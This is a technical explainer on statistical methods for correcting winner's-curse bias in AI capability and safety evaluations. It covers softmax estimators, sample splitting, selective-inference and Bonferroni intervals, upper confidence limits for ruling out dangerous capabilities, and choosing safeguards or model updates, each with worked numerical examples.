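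The reason for using softmax is that hard selection is unstable near ties. When two configurations score nearly the same, a few tasks can change which one leads and make the estimate jump, and the bootstrap formula does not account for these jumps. Zhang and colleagues simulated two configurations on 500 tasks with T = 0.1 and checked how often each method's 95% interval contained that method's own target. Coverage with hard selection fell to 89.8% when the true scores were roughly four to six points apart, while coverage with softmax stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%. But at a gap of four points and T = 0.1, softmax gives the better configuration only about 60% of the weight, so its interval is for a weighted average of the two configurations' scores, not for the better configuration's score.

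### What the MMLU-Pro experiment measures

The main experiment used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. It tested eleven open models with two tuners (random search and DSPy, which optimises prompts automatically) and four search budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, giving 44 combinations of model and budget for each subject and tuner. The table shows each method's average difference from a common reference value, in percentage points. The two splitting methods use hard selection.

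| Subject and tuner | Naive maximum | One split | Repeated splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The naive maximum's measured bias of one to three points does not show that luck inflates it by that much, or that SIREN removes the inflation, because the reference used to measure bias is itself a softmax average, with T = 1 in these runs. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a configuration that scores ten points more than another gets only about 11% more weight. Suppose one configuration on a shortlist of ten has a true score of 40% and the other nine have 30%. The softmax average is 31.1%, almost the same as the plain average of 31%. A perfect measurement of the best configuration would therefore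 show a "bias" of nearly nine points without any luck.

The results for Phi-3.5 on mathematics show how much this can matter. With random search and the smallest budget, the untuned default scored 19.2%. The naive maximum was 23.4%, and repeated splits, which score each winner on questions not used to select it, gave 23.5%. SIREN's estimate was 17.4%, which implies that tuning made the model worse, even though the search had found a prompt about four points better than the default. Under the comparison with the common reference, SIREN's conclusion counts as correct and the other methods' conclusions count as wrong.

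In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare each method with its own target across all 176 combinations. The naive maximum's average absolute error drops from 1.85 points to 0.22, about the same as SIREN's 0.24, and both methods are right equally often about whether tuning helped. Most of the naive maximum's apparent bias therefore came from the difference between a good configuration and a typical one.

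The 0.22-point error reflects how often a redraw of the questions picks a slightly worse configuration, so it doesn't estimate the remaining luck either. To obtain the naive maximum's target, Zhang and colleagues redrew questions from the observed results 10,000 times, picked the highest-scoring configuration each time, and looked up its score in the full table. That score can't exceed the table's maximum, so the error is never negative. The comparison treats the table as the truth, so it leaves out luck in the table itself. With about 1,000 questions, that luck would add about two points to the top score among ten equally good configurations with independent errors, and fewer if their errors were correlated.

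The cleaner evidence that SIREN removes selection luck comes from simulations in which every configuration is equally good, so softmax and hard selection have the same target. With 500 tasks, the naive maximum was 1.5 points too high for three configurations and 4.0 points too high for fifty, while SIREN stayed within 0.3 points of the true score. On MMLU-Pro, SIREN also estimates its own weighted average accurately, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities seldom want that average.

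An attacker who has found a scaffold that works will use it alone, so a softmax blend of several configurations can understate what the attacker could achieve. On law questions that neither the search nor SIREN had used, Zhang and colleagues found that the tuner's chosen configuration scored higher than the blend, by 0.35 points in one experiment and 0.80 in another. The gap may be larger for scaffolds, because prompts for multiple-choice questions differ little. If a shortlist contains one scaffold with a working command line and nine without, the blend could miss most of the capability. Lowering T moves the estimate towards the leader's score but brings back the problem with near-ties. For a safety evaluation, hard selection with repeated splits seems the better choice, although its interval is less reliable and its estimate still tends to fall below the searched maximum.

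### When the held-out tasks aren't independent

Splitting works because luck on one side is independent of luck on the other, which is no longer true when related tasks fall on both sides. If a suite has ten families of five similar hacking tasks, a random split puts members of most families on both sides. A scaffold that happens to contain the right trick for one family will then do well on both the search tasks and the scoring tasks, though it would do no better on unfamiliar networks. The evaluator should assign whole families to one side. The interval must also be wider: if results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, 25 scoring tasks in five families give only about as much information as eight independent tasks, and the standard error at a score of 44% rises from 10 percentage points to 17.

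Splitting also fails to remove errors in the scoring method. Bastani and colleagues, in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study policies whose results nobody has observed, such as a new way of assigning refugees to cities. Analysts often train a model to predict the results and then score the policy with it. Even when they choose the policy with one model and score it with another, trained on separate data, the bias is

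expected estimate − true value = average prediction error on the choices the policy makes

Random errors cancel out, but two models of the same type tend to be wrong in the same places. Optimisation then steers the policy towards the places where the prediction is too favourable. In one example, the true benefit of a dose rises steadily up to 99% of the maximum dose and then drops to zero. A straight line fits this closely, with a typical error of about 6% of the peak. Choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit leads to the maximum dose, where the line predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit but the true benefit is zero. More data or another split would produce the same line.

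Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee placement with 43 locations, setting the employment odds so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real placements, made with the same kind of method, range from 22% to 75%.

They note that the problem doesn't arise when analysts choose from a finite set of options and measure each one's results directly, as when they run a list of scaffolds on hacking tasks and check whether each exploit works. It may arise when a language model grades free-text biology answers, because the grader might overrate long, confident protocols. A search would then favour prompts that produce such protocols, and the grader would overrate them on the held-out tasks too.

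When evaluating policies, researchers can fix this by correcting the model's predictions with a random sample of real outcomes, which keeps the estimate unbiased however poor the model is. Evaluators can do the same with human grades. Suppose the grader passes 60% of the winning configuration's held-out answers. Experts then re-mark 20 of all those answers, chosen at random, and fail three that the grader passed but agree with it on the rest. Three of 20 is 15%, so the corrected score is 45%, with an additional standard error of about eight points because the experts re-marked only 20 answers.

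## Confidence intervals that allow for the choice of the winner

Sample splitting chooses a configuration on some tasks and scores it on the rest, so neither step uses the whole suite. Methods from *selective inference*, a branch of statistics, can use all the data for both steps and then adjust the interval to account for the choice. These intervals differ in width and in whether they cover the winner's true score, the highest true score among the configurations searched, or both.

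Two cases show how the methods behave. In both, an evaluator runs 20 configurations on 50 tasks, and each configuration's score has an independent error with a standard error of 6.5 points. Nineteen of the configurations average 30%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about what chance alone would produce. The best of these scores 40%. In the first case, a near-tie, the twentieth configuration scores 42%. In the second, a clear win, it scores 70%, perhaps because it is the only scaffold with a working command line.

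An ordinary two-sided 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 12.7 points, on each side of the score. That gives 29% to 55% for the near-tie and 57% to 83% for the clear win. If all twenty configurations were equally good, the winner's interval would contain its true score only about 60% of the time (0.975^20), and when it missed, it would nearly always be too high.

### Covering every configuration at once

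A *simultaneous* method makes the intervals wide enough that, 95% of the time, all twenty contain their true scores. The winner's interval is then valid whichever configuration wins.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% error rate by the number of configurations. Each interval may miss the true value 0.25% of the time, so it must extend 3.02 standard errors, or 19.6 points, on each side. The near-tie interval becomes 22% to 62%, and the clear-win interval 50% to 90%. The correction is valid however the errors are correlated, but the intervals are wider than necessary when the errors are positively correlated.

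The *maximum statistic* accounts for the correlation between the configurations' errors. The evaluator bootstraps the tasks and records, for each resample, the largest distance in standard errors between any configuration's resampled score and its score on the full suite. The 95th percentile of these distances replaces 3.02. It is almost 3.02 if the errors are independent, about 2.9 if their correlation is 0.5, about 2.5 if it is 0.9, and 1.96 if all the configurations solve exactly the same tasks.

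When all the simultaneous intervals have the same width, the winner's interval also covers the searched maximum. If every interval contains its configuration's true score, the best configuration's true score is at most 19.6 points above its own measured score, and so at most 19.6 points above the top measured score. It is also at least as high as the winner's true score, which is at most 19.6 points below the top measured score.

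### Conditioning on the win

Conditional methods use the top score to draw inferences about the winner, given that it won. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews these methods and traces a foundational result to Lee and colleagues, who in 2016 derived the distribution of a regression coefficient selected using the data. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) develops the approach for the best of several options.

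Suppose the winner scored x, the runner-up scored l, and the errors are independent and normal with standard error σ. The winner could not have won with a score below l, so its score follows a *truncated normal distribution*, a bell curve with everything below l cut off. If its true score is μ, the chance of a score of x or more is

Q((x − μ)/σ) / Q((l − μ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw exceeds z. The value of μ that makes this ratio 0.5 is a *median-unbiased* estimate, equally likely to be too high or too low. The values that make it 0.025 and 0.975 are the ends of a 95% interval.

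In the clear win, the cut-off at 40% is so far below the winner's score that the estimate stays at 70% and the interval at 57% to 83%. In the near-tie, the estimate falls from 42% to 29%, and the interval runs from −36% to 53%. Since a success rate can't be negative, the lower end doesn't rule out any possible success rate.

The interval is so long because a narrow win is compatible with very low true scores. A configuration with a true score of 10% would almost never score above 40% on 50 tasks. But if it did, it would probably score only just above 40%, which is what the evaluator saw. According to Neufeld and colleagues, Kivaranovic and Leeb proved in 2021 that such intervals have infinite expected length. The interval shrinks quickly as the lead grows. With a lead of two standard errors, or 13 points, the lower end is about 15 points below the score.

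Correlated errors also help, because they make the difference between two scores less noisy. If every pair has correlation ρ, the formula still applies if the evaluator divides the winner's lead by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 turns the two-point lead into an effective lead of four points, which raises the lower end of the interval from −36% to 2%.

Conditional intervals have a stronger guarantee than simultaneous ones. Neufeld and colleagues simulated candidates with independent errors of standard deviation 1, where one candidate had a true mean of 4 and the others had true means of 0. Bonferroni intervals meant to be right 90% of the time covered the winner's true mean in 98% of the experiments. Coverage was 100% when the best candidate won but only 81% when another candidate won. Neufeld and colleagues object that an analyst who picks the wrong candidate is also more likely to misjudge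 its value.

This objection matters most to someone who intends to deploy the winner. An evaluator who wants to know how capable a model is cares less about which scaffold produced the number, so coverage averaged over possible winners may be enough. Neither guarantee ensures that a conditional interval covers the highest true score among the configurations searched. In the near-tie, the upper limit of 53% applies to the configuration that scored 42%, and another configuration may have a higher true score.

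### Hybrid intervals

The *hybrid* method of Andrews and colleagues uses a simultaneous interval to limit the length of the conditional one. For 95% coverage it typically works as follows:

1. Compute a simultaneous interval with an error rate of 0.5%. For 20 configurations it extends 3.66 standard errors, or 23.7 points, on each side of the top score.
2. Compute the conditional interval under the further condition that the winner's true score lies inside the first interval.
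3. Use a slightly smaller error rate in the second step, so that the total remains 5%.

In the near-tie case, the interval becomes 18% to 53%, with an estimate of 29%. In the clear-win case, it is still about 57% to 83%, only half a percentage point longer than the ordinary interval. A hybrid interval covers the winner's true score on average over possible winners, but it doesn't guarantee coverage conditional on which configuration won.

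Andrews and colleagues compared the methods on estimates of how well American neighbourhoods serve children from poorer families. In each of the 50 largest commuting zones, they selected the neighbourhoods with the highest estimated adult incomes for such children. Before correction, the selected neighbourhoods appeared to raise adult income by 12.25 percentile points more than the neighbourhoods where families using housing vouchers lived. The hybrid method lowered this estimate to 10.27 and the conditional method to 8.19. The average interval was 1.13 points wide without correction, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional method.

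Andrews and colleagues also reanalysed a trial of job training at 13 American sites. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, while the other twelve had little effect. A later attempt to reproduce the San Jose programme at 12 new sites found no benefit. Simulations based on the trial suggested that ordinary 95% intervals would cover the winning site's true effect only about 80% of the time. Yet the conditional and hybrid intervals for San Jose were close to the ordinary one, because its lead was large. They concluded that luck in choosing the site could not by itself explain the failure to replicate. An evaluator whose best scaffold fails on a new suite could use the same check to separate luck from a real difference between the suites.

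### Ignoring configurations that were never in contention

A Bonferroni correction widens the interval as much for a configuration that is far behind as for a close rival. *Locally simultaneous inference*, by Zrnic and Fithian, uses part of the allowed error probability to rule out configurations that are far behind, then corrects only for those that remain. This leaves less error probability for the interval itself, so it stays slightly wider than the ordinary one even when the winner is obvious.

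*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes the *zoom correction*, which largely avoids widening the interval to account for configurations far below the best. It tests whether each possible set of true scores is compatible with the measured scores. Each test allows large errors for configurations far below the best in that set, so nearly all of the 5% chance of error is allocated to those near the top. The interval contains every value of the winner's true score that appears in a compatible set.

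A version that makes no assumption about correlation needs only a short calculation. Let S(r) be the chance that a score is more than r away from its true value in either direction, and gap(j) the distance from the top score to configuration j's score. The interval extends downwards and upwards by the values of r that solve

downwards: 0.05 = sum over j of S(max{r, (gap(j) − r)/3})

upwards: 0.05 = sum over j of S(max{r, (gap(j) + r)/3})

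As the gaps grow, the other configurations drop out of the sums, and the interval reduces to the ordinary one. Zrnic and Fithian prove that the interval covers both the searched maximum and the winner's true score.

On a suite of 50 tasks, the correction rarely improves on Bonferroni. The upper end of the interval is the same unless some configuration trails the winner by more than twice the Bonferroni distance (39 points), and the lower end is the same unless one trails by more than 78 points. The near-tie interval is therefore identical to Bonferroni's, and the clear-win interval is only about a point shorter. With the same scores on 500 tasks, the clear-win interval would extend about 4 points on each side instead of Bonferroni's 6.

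Zrnic and Fithian also use the method to list the candidates that might truly be best. On Chatbot Arena data, with language models ranked by win rate, the zoom correction left six models on the list and a Bonferroni-style correction left nine.

### Adding noise to the choice

Conditional intervals are long near ties because conditioning on which configuration won removes much of the information in its score. Randomised methods make the choice depend less closely on the exact scores. Using the idea behind *data fission*, an evaluator might add random noise to each score, pick the configuration with the highest noisy score, and then estimate its true score from the information left out of the noisy one.

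*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (Perry, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation to compare data fission with methods that centre the interval on the selected score and widen it. All the candidates had the same true value. Data fission gave shorter intervals on average than even the shortest centred interval with the same coverage, which an analyst could compute only by knowing the true value. Centred intervals have to be wide because the selected score tends to be too high.

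Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, published in July, randomise the choice in a way that keeps the calculation simple. For a single winner, the method has three steps:

1. Choose a configuration at random, using softmax weights as the probabilities. The temperature is τs, where s is the standard deviation of the scores across configurations.
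2. Set τ to q/ln(K), where K is the number of configurations. This keeps the expected loss in measured score, compared with taking the leader, to at most q standard deviations.
3. Multiply the normal density of the chosen configuration's score by its probability of being chosen at that score, rescale the result so that it integrates to 1, and use this curve in place of the truncated normal.

The probability in step 3 changes smoothly with the score, so the curve has no sharp cut-off. In the clear win with q = 1, the method would choose the leader almost every time. In the near-tie, it would choose a configuration that is two points behind about 40% as often as it chooses the leader.

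Bakshi and colleagues selected three winners at a time in simulations with normal data. Conditional intervals without randomisation were 452.5% longer than their randomised intervals when the candidates were close and 98.9% longer when they were well separated. The randomised intervals were no longer than zoom intervals, despite having a stronger guarantee. However, each randomised interval is for the true score of a configuration that the random draw selects. If a safety evaluator's draw misses the top-scoring scaffold, the interval will be for a different scaffold from the one an attacker would probably copy.

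### Pulling the winner back towards the group

*Shrinkage* estimates apply Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy with the group's average as the value expected beforehand. If the true scores have variance τ² around that average (this τ is a spread, not the temperature above), the estimate is

average + w × (score − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the share of the variation between scores that comes from real differences. *Empirical Bayes* methods estimate τ² from the scores by taking the observed variance and subtracting the variance expected by chance. *Hierarchical Bayesian* models assign probability distributions to the average and the spread, and estimate everything together. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES framework applies such models to AI evaluations.

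In the near-tie, the twenty scores vary only slightly more than chance would explain, so w is 0.11 and the winner's estimate falls from 42% to 32%. This correction works very well if the configurations are about equally good.

In the clear win, w is 0.65 and the estimate falls from 70% to 57%. If the evaluator treats the fitted average and spread as exact, the 95% interval runs from 46% to 67% and excludes the measured score. The calculation assumes that true scores follow a bell curve, which is a bad fit for nineteen similar scaffolds and one exceptional one. If the threshold were 60%, the estimate would fall below it and the evaluator would miss the most important result of the search. A prior from earlier searches in which nothing worked can lower the estimate further. With an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 5 points, it would reduce the 70% to 45%. A prior that allows for two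 groups, such as working and broken scaffolds, would leave the score almost unchanged.

Andrews and colleagues found the same weakness in the neighbourhood data, where true effects did not follow a bell curve. In their simulations, empirical Bayes intervals contained the true effect between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the commuting zone. Dangerous-capability searches often look for one configuration that works when most do not, so a bell-curve prior is a poor default.

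### The two cases side by side

| Method | Near-tie (score 42%) | Clear win (score 70%) | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29% to 55% | 57% to 83% | A configuration chosen in advance |
| Bonferroni | 22% to 62% | 50% to 90% | Winner's true score and searched maximum |
| Conditional | −36% to 53% | 57% to 83% | Winner's true score, whichever configuration won |
| Hybrid | 18% to 53% | 57% to 83% | Winner's true score, on average over winners |
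| Zoom | 22% to 62% | 50% to 89% | Winner's true score and searched maximum |
| Empirical Bayes | 28% to 36% | 46% to 67% | Winner's true score, if the prior is right |

The hybrid interval seems the best of these for the winner's true score. It is nearly as short as the ordinary interval when the winner is clear, and it remains usable when the winner is unclear. Zrnic and Fithian also think it is usually the most powerful method when errors are roughly normal with known correlations, and suggest using the zoom correction as its first step. For the searched maximum, only the Bonferroni and zoom intervals in the table are valid, and their upper ends in the near-tie are about nine points higher than the hybrid's.

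### Which method for which aim

In *Valuing Winners* (May 2026), Berman, Zhang and Zhao compared corrections for experiments that test several treatments. They measured error against both the winner's true score and the searched maximum. They also measured *regret*, the difference between the two, which is what a decision maker loses by using the winner instead of the best option.

The main simulations had two treatments with 10 to 50 people each, about as small as many capability suites. Berman and colleagues express the true gap between treatments in standard deviations of a single person's outcome. For pass-or-fail tasks with a success rate near 30%, gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to about 9, 23 and 37 percentage points.

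| Aim | Tied treatments | Gap of 0.2 to 0.5 | Gap of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on average | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting or bootstrap | Uncorrected score |
| Small squared error | Bootstrap | Shrinkage or uncorrected score | Uncorrected score |
| Interval with correct coverage | Sample splitting | Empirical likelihood or hybrid | Ordinary interval |
| Low regret | No difference | Highest score on all the data | Highest score on all the data |

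Berman and colleagues propose a new interval based on *empirical likelihood*. For each possible value of the higher true mean, the method measures how much the analyst would have to reweight the observed results to match that value, and it excludes values that need too much reweighting. It uses a different cut-off when the treatments look tied. With pass-or-fail outcomes in small samples, hybrid and sample-splitting intervals contained the true value too rarely, while the empirical likelihood interval contained it close to 95% of the time.

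They then imitated a commercial testing platform with 2 to 10 treatments, of which 82% on average had no effect. Cross-fitting had the least bias with few treatments, but shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number of treatments grew. Choosing the treatment with the highest score on all the data always gave the lowest regret. An evaluator can choose a scaffold this way and still correct the reported score, because choosing the scaffold and estimating its score are separate steps.

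These rankings may not carry over exactly to capability searches. Each treatment had its own participants, whereas configurations are usually tested on the same tasks. Ten treatments are also few compared with the number of configurations in a long search.

### Assumptions that a capability search breaks

The intervals above assume that the evaluator listed the configurations before seeing any results. For some automated searches, it is enough that a simultaneous interval covers every configuration the search could have produced. Suppose a search makes ten successive changes and picks each from four options based on the results so far. It could produce about 1.4 million configurations, so Bonferroni would need a margin of 5.5 standard errors instead of 3.0, or 36 points instead of 20. This approach does not work when an engineer freely rewrites a scaffold after reading its failures, because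 the possible configurations cannot be listed.

Conditional and hybrid methods also need an exact selection rule, such as "take the highest score". If the evaluator passes over the top scaffold because it is too expensive, or stops searching when a score looks alarming, the truncated normal is conditioned on the wrong event. Neufeld and colleagues warn that this kind of conditional inference is unlikely to suit informal, unrecorded exploration. Simultaneous intervals remain valid for any choice from a fixed list, including one based on judgement.

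The normal approximation is poor on small suites, especially when scores are close to zero. If all twenty configurations fail all 50 tasks, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 7.1% for one configuration chosen in advance and 12.5% after a Bonferroni correction for twenty. Ties are also common when scores move in steps of two points, and the truncated-normal formula has no solution for them.

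Bonferroni with exact binomial limits is therefore the safest of these methods for a small task suite and a hand-built set of configurations, provided the evaluator fixes the list of configurations before running them on the tasks used for the final estimate.

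## The case that an inflated maximum errs on the safe side

Evaluators trying to rule out a danger can tolerate an overestimate more easily than an underestimate. On this view, they should report the maximum uncorrected, because a downward correction can take it below the ability they want to bound. In the earlier example of 20 configurations whose true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, subtracting all of the winner's luck gives 46% on average, three points less than the best configuration on the list can achieve. Berman and colleagues show that the overestimate of the winner equals the overestimate of the best option plus the regret, which is the best option's true score minus the winner's. A correction aimed at the winner therefore subtracts the regret as well.

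An estimate that is too high on average can still be too low in a single experiment. An evaluator can get a guarantee from upper confidence limits, which require a smaller adjustment than the corrections for two-sided intervals suggest.

### The largest of the upper limits

Suppose the evaluator fixes a list of configurations, tests them, calculates an ordinary one-sided 95% upper limit for each, and reports the largest. That number is a valid 95% upper limit for the searched maximum, whether the list has two configurations or two thousand. The proof is short:

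1. Call the configuration with the highest true score B. True scores don't depend on the data, so B is the same configuration however the test turns out.
2. B's own limit is at least as high as B's true score at least 95% of the time.
3. The largest limit on the list is at least as high as B's limit. Whenever B's limit covers B's true score, which is the searched maximum, the largest limit covers it too.

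The evaluator doesn't need to know which configuration is B, and the errors can be correlated in any way. The largest limit also covers the winner's true score, because that score can't exceed the searched maximum. In the earlier near-tie, where the top score was 42% on 50 tasks, the largest limit is about 53%, while the two-sided Bonferroni interval reached 62%.

The largest upper limit may belong to a configuration that didn't score highest. Suppose a cheap scaffold solves 10 of 50 tasks and an expensive one solves 1 of 10. The cheap scaffold's upper limit is 32%, but the expensive one's is 39% because it was tested on only ten tasks, and the evaluator has to report the higher figure.

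Statisticians call this reasoning the intersection-union principle, and *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) proves it for tests. Li, Fan and Yang (2026), in *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies*, apply it to lower limits in clinical trials. To find out whether a treatment helps under every reasonable way of ranking the outcomes, they calculate a lower limit for each ranking and report the smallest. In simulations with six ways of comparing patients, limits meant to hold 97.5% of the time held 97.4% to 99.4% of the time. When the treatment had no effect under any of the six, the method wrongly claimed a benefit in less than 1% of trials, although 2.5% was allowed. Similarly, the upper limit for a capability has roughly its stated coverage when one configuration is clearly best and is too cautious when many are tied.

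A lower limit on the searched maximum, unlike an upper limit, needs a correction for the number of configurations. If twenty configurations are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest of their individual 95% lower limits lies above the true maximum 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20), because only one of the twenty has to be too high. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this by placing each lower limit 2.81 standard errors below the score instead of 1.645. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives the general rule: a claim that at least one result passes needs an adjusted error rate, but a claim that all of them pass doesn't. The adjustment is therefore needed to claim that some configuration exceeds the threshold, but not to claim that every configuration is below it.

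### Forty configurations and no successes

Suppose an evaluator tries 40 configurations on 20 tasks each and nothing succeeds. The exact upper limit for one configuration is the success rate at which 20 straight failures would have a probability of just 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

All forty configurations have the same upper limit of about 14%, so that limit also applies to the best of them. An unnecessary Bonferroni correction would double it to 28%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of limit, the exact Clopper-Pearson limit, to harmful outputs. The lower limit doesn't help here because it is zero whenever a sample contains no harmful output.

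Pooling all 800 runs gives a limit of about 0.4% on the average configuration's success rate, but an attacker would use the configuration that works best. If 39 configurations never work and the fortieth works 10% of the time, the average success rate is 0.25%, and there is still a 12% chance that all 800 runs fail.

Even for the average, the pooled limit is valid only if each run uses an independently drawn task. If all the configurations attempt the same 20 tasks, and each can solve the same tenth of all tasks of this kind, there is a 12% chance that the sample contains no solvable tasks. The evaluator would then see 800 failures even though the configurations' average true score is 10%.

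When a configuration has no successes, the limit depends on how many tasks it was tested on, so with a fixed number of runs, testing more configurations makes each estimate less precise.

| Use of 800 runs, all failures | 95% upper limit | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 configurations, 20 tasks each | 13.9% | The best of 40 |
| 10 configurations, 80 tasks each | 3.7% | The best of 10 |
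| 2 configurations, 400 tasks each | 0.7% | The better of 2 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% rate with 5% error takes 299 independent trials without a success. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends using tests that discriminate better, rather than more prompts. If a testing procedure would elicit the harm 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% from an acceptable one, a single failure to elicit it divides the odds of danger by nine. A fixed benchmark on which the two models' rates are 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts, none eliciting the harm, to reduce the odds as much. These rates are illustrative, but they suggest that one failure by a very good scaffold can be stronger evidence against danger than hundreds by poor ones.

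### Lists that change after the first results

The proof relies on B being fixed before the test. If an engineer reads the failures and writes a new scaffold in response, the list depends on the test results. This usually raises the new scaffold's score on those tasks by more than its true score, which is still an error on the safe side. But the score can also be too low. If she writes a better scaffold only when the first one does badly, the better scaffold exists mainly when the tasks happened to be hard, and those same tasks lower its score too.

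Dropping configurations afterwards is worse, because an evaluator who discards the top score as a probable glitch may be discarding B, and the remaining limits don't apply to B.

The evaluator can solve both problems by freezing a shortlist of configurations, running all of them on held-out tasks and reporting the largest upper limit. That limit covers the best configuration on the shortlist. Scoring only the winner on held-out tasks, as in ordinary sample splitting, gives a limit for the winner alone. A longer shortlist requires more runs but doesn't widen any of the individual limits.

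### Limits too loose to clear anything

A cautious limit can be useless. With 20 tasks per configuration, no model's limit can be below 14%, so a rule that restricts any model with a limit above 10% would restrict every model, including one that can't do any of the tasks.

Near-ties also cause false alarms on larger suites. Suppose twenty configurations all have a true score of 30%, the suite has 50 tasks, and the company restricts the model unless the upper limit is below 50%. A single configuration chosen in advance would trigger the restriction 14% of the time, but at least one of twenty independent configurations would trigger it 95% of the time. Those restrictions could keep the model from security teams and biologists who would use it well, and a test that nearly always triggers them doesn't help distinguish between models. With 500 tasks, the largest upper limit would average about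 37%, so the company could clear the model without correcting for selection.

### When the lowest score wins

The error is on the unsafe side when people choose the lowest score. A company might test 20 safeguards against 50 attacks each and deploy the one that let the fewest through. If every safeguard really lets through 30%, the lowest measured rate will average about 18%, and the chosen safeguard's ordinary 95% upper confidence limit will be below its true rate 56% of the time. Picking the training checkpoint that gave the fewest harmful answers or the refusal threshold that looked safest has the same effect.

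Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, warn about this way of choosing settings for trained models. They build on *Learn then Test* (2021), which replaces the search for the lowest measured risk with a test of every candidate:

1. Set the highest risk that is acceptable.
2. For each candidate, test the hypothesis that its true risk is above that level.
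3. Adjust the tests for the number of candidates, and choose only from those that pass.

With a Bonferroni adjustment for twenty safeguards and an acceptable rate of 10%, a safeguard has to stop 57 out of 57 attacks to pass. If the company had only one safeguard, 29 out of 29 would be enough. It could also pick the safeguard that looks best and test only that one on 29 new attacks.

Many evaluations combine the two kinds of selection, because testers try several attack methods on each of several safeguards. If 20 safeguards and 40 methods are all listed in advance, the company needs a penalty for the number of safeguards but not for the number of methods. For each safeguard, it can calculate an upper limit for every method at an error rate of 5%/20 and take the largest. It can then choose freely among the safeguards.

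### Comparing two searched scores

To show that a new model is no more capable than an old one, an evaluator needs an upper limit on the new model's capability and a lower limit on the old one's. A lucky high score for the new model is a safe error, though it may raise a false alarm, but a lucky high score for the old model can hide a real increase in capability. Each error is more likely when the evaluator tries more configurations on that model than on the other.

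*Uplift* studies compare what people achieve with a model and without it. If the evaluators pick the best of many ways to use the model but give the comparison group one fixed set of tools, luck exaggerates the uplift. The unequal effort also exaggerates it, because better instructions or search tools might have helped the comparison group too. Both errors are safe for someone ruling out danger, since they make the model look more dangerous. Comparing the model with the highest-scoring of several existing tools is riskier, because luck in that tool's score makes the uplift look smaller.

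Zhang and colleagues compare systems at equal search budgets that they set beforehand. This removes the most obvious imbalance, but equal budgets don't guarantee equally good elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that when two teams each test a model with their own best scaffold, the result mixes differences between the models with differences between the scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that on some benchmarks, changing only the scaffold can substantially change which models appear best, and recommends running the same models on several scaffolds. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) opts for no elicitation for the sake of consistency, but acknowledges that a default prompt may also suit some models better than others.

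A lucky older score can also cause the search to reject good changes. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes an automated search that revises a scaffold in rounds and keeps a change if it beats the current score. Three of the accepted versions scored 31.6%, 32.7% and 32.3% when the search picked them, but 28.2%, 28.8% and 30.5% when measured again. When the next change is compared with a lucky score, a harmless change looks harmful and a small improvement may be rejected. The search can then miss better configurations, which lowers the searched maximum. Measuring each accepted version again before judging the next change corrects this.

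### Auditing an update against a lucky parent

*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies a case where luck in the older model's score is useful. A developer scores several models once on a panel of tasks and keeps the top scorer, the *parent*. The developer then trains the parent further to produce the *child*, and wants to know whether the child is better. The usual advice is to discard the parent's lucky results and run both models on fresh tasks. If the developer reuses those results instead, only the child has to run, so 256 model runs give 256 comparisons on the old tasks, compared with 128 on new ones.

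Selection makes the parent look too good, and the parent's score enters the gain with a minus sign:

measured gain − true gain = child's luck − parent's luck

The child's score includes some of the luck in the parent's score, but usually not all of it, so the measured gain tends to be too small. In Chen and Li's accuracy studies, the parents' scores were 1.3 to 3.3 points too high on average, and the measured gains were 1.1 to 1.8 points too low.

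An average in the right direction doesn't limit how often the developer accepts a bad update, so Chen and Li use an exact one-sided McNemar test. It counts *repairs* (tasks the parent failed and the child passed) and *regressions* (tasks the parent passed and the child failed), and ignores tasks on which they agree. With b repairs and c regressions, the p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, and the developer accepts the child if this is 5% or less. In two of their cases, a child with 36 repairs and 15 regressions passed the test with a p-value of 0.2%, and one with 34 repairs and 22 regressions failed with 7%.

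If the child is no better than the parent, each disagreement is at most 50% likely to be a repair, meaning a task the parent fails and the child passes. Choosing the parent for its top score can only make the test stricter. Changing a regression into a repair would mean the parent fails a task it had passed, which makes it less likely to have been the top scorer. Selected parents therefore tend to come with fewer repairs, and the chance of accepting a child that is no better stays at or below 5%. Chen and Li prove this for any pattern of correlation between the models' results on the same task.

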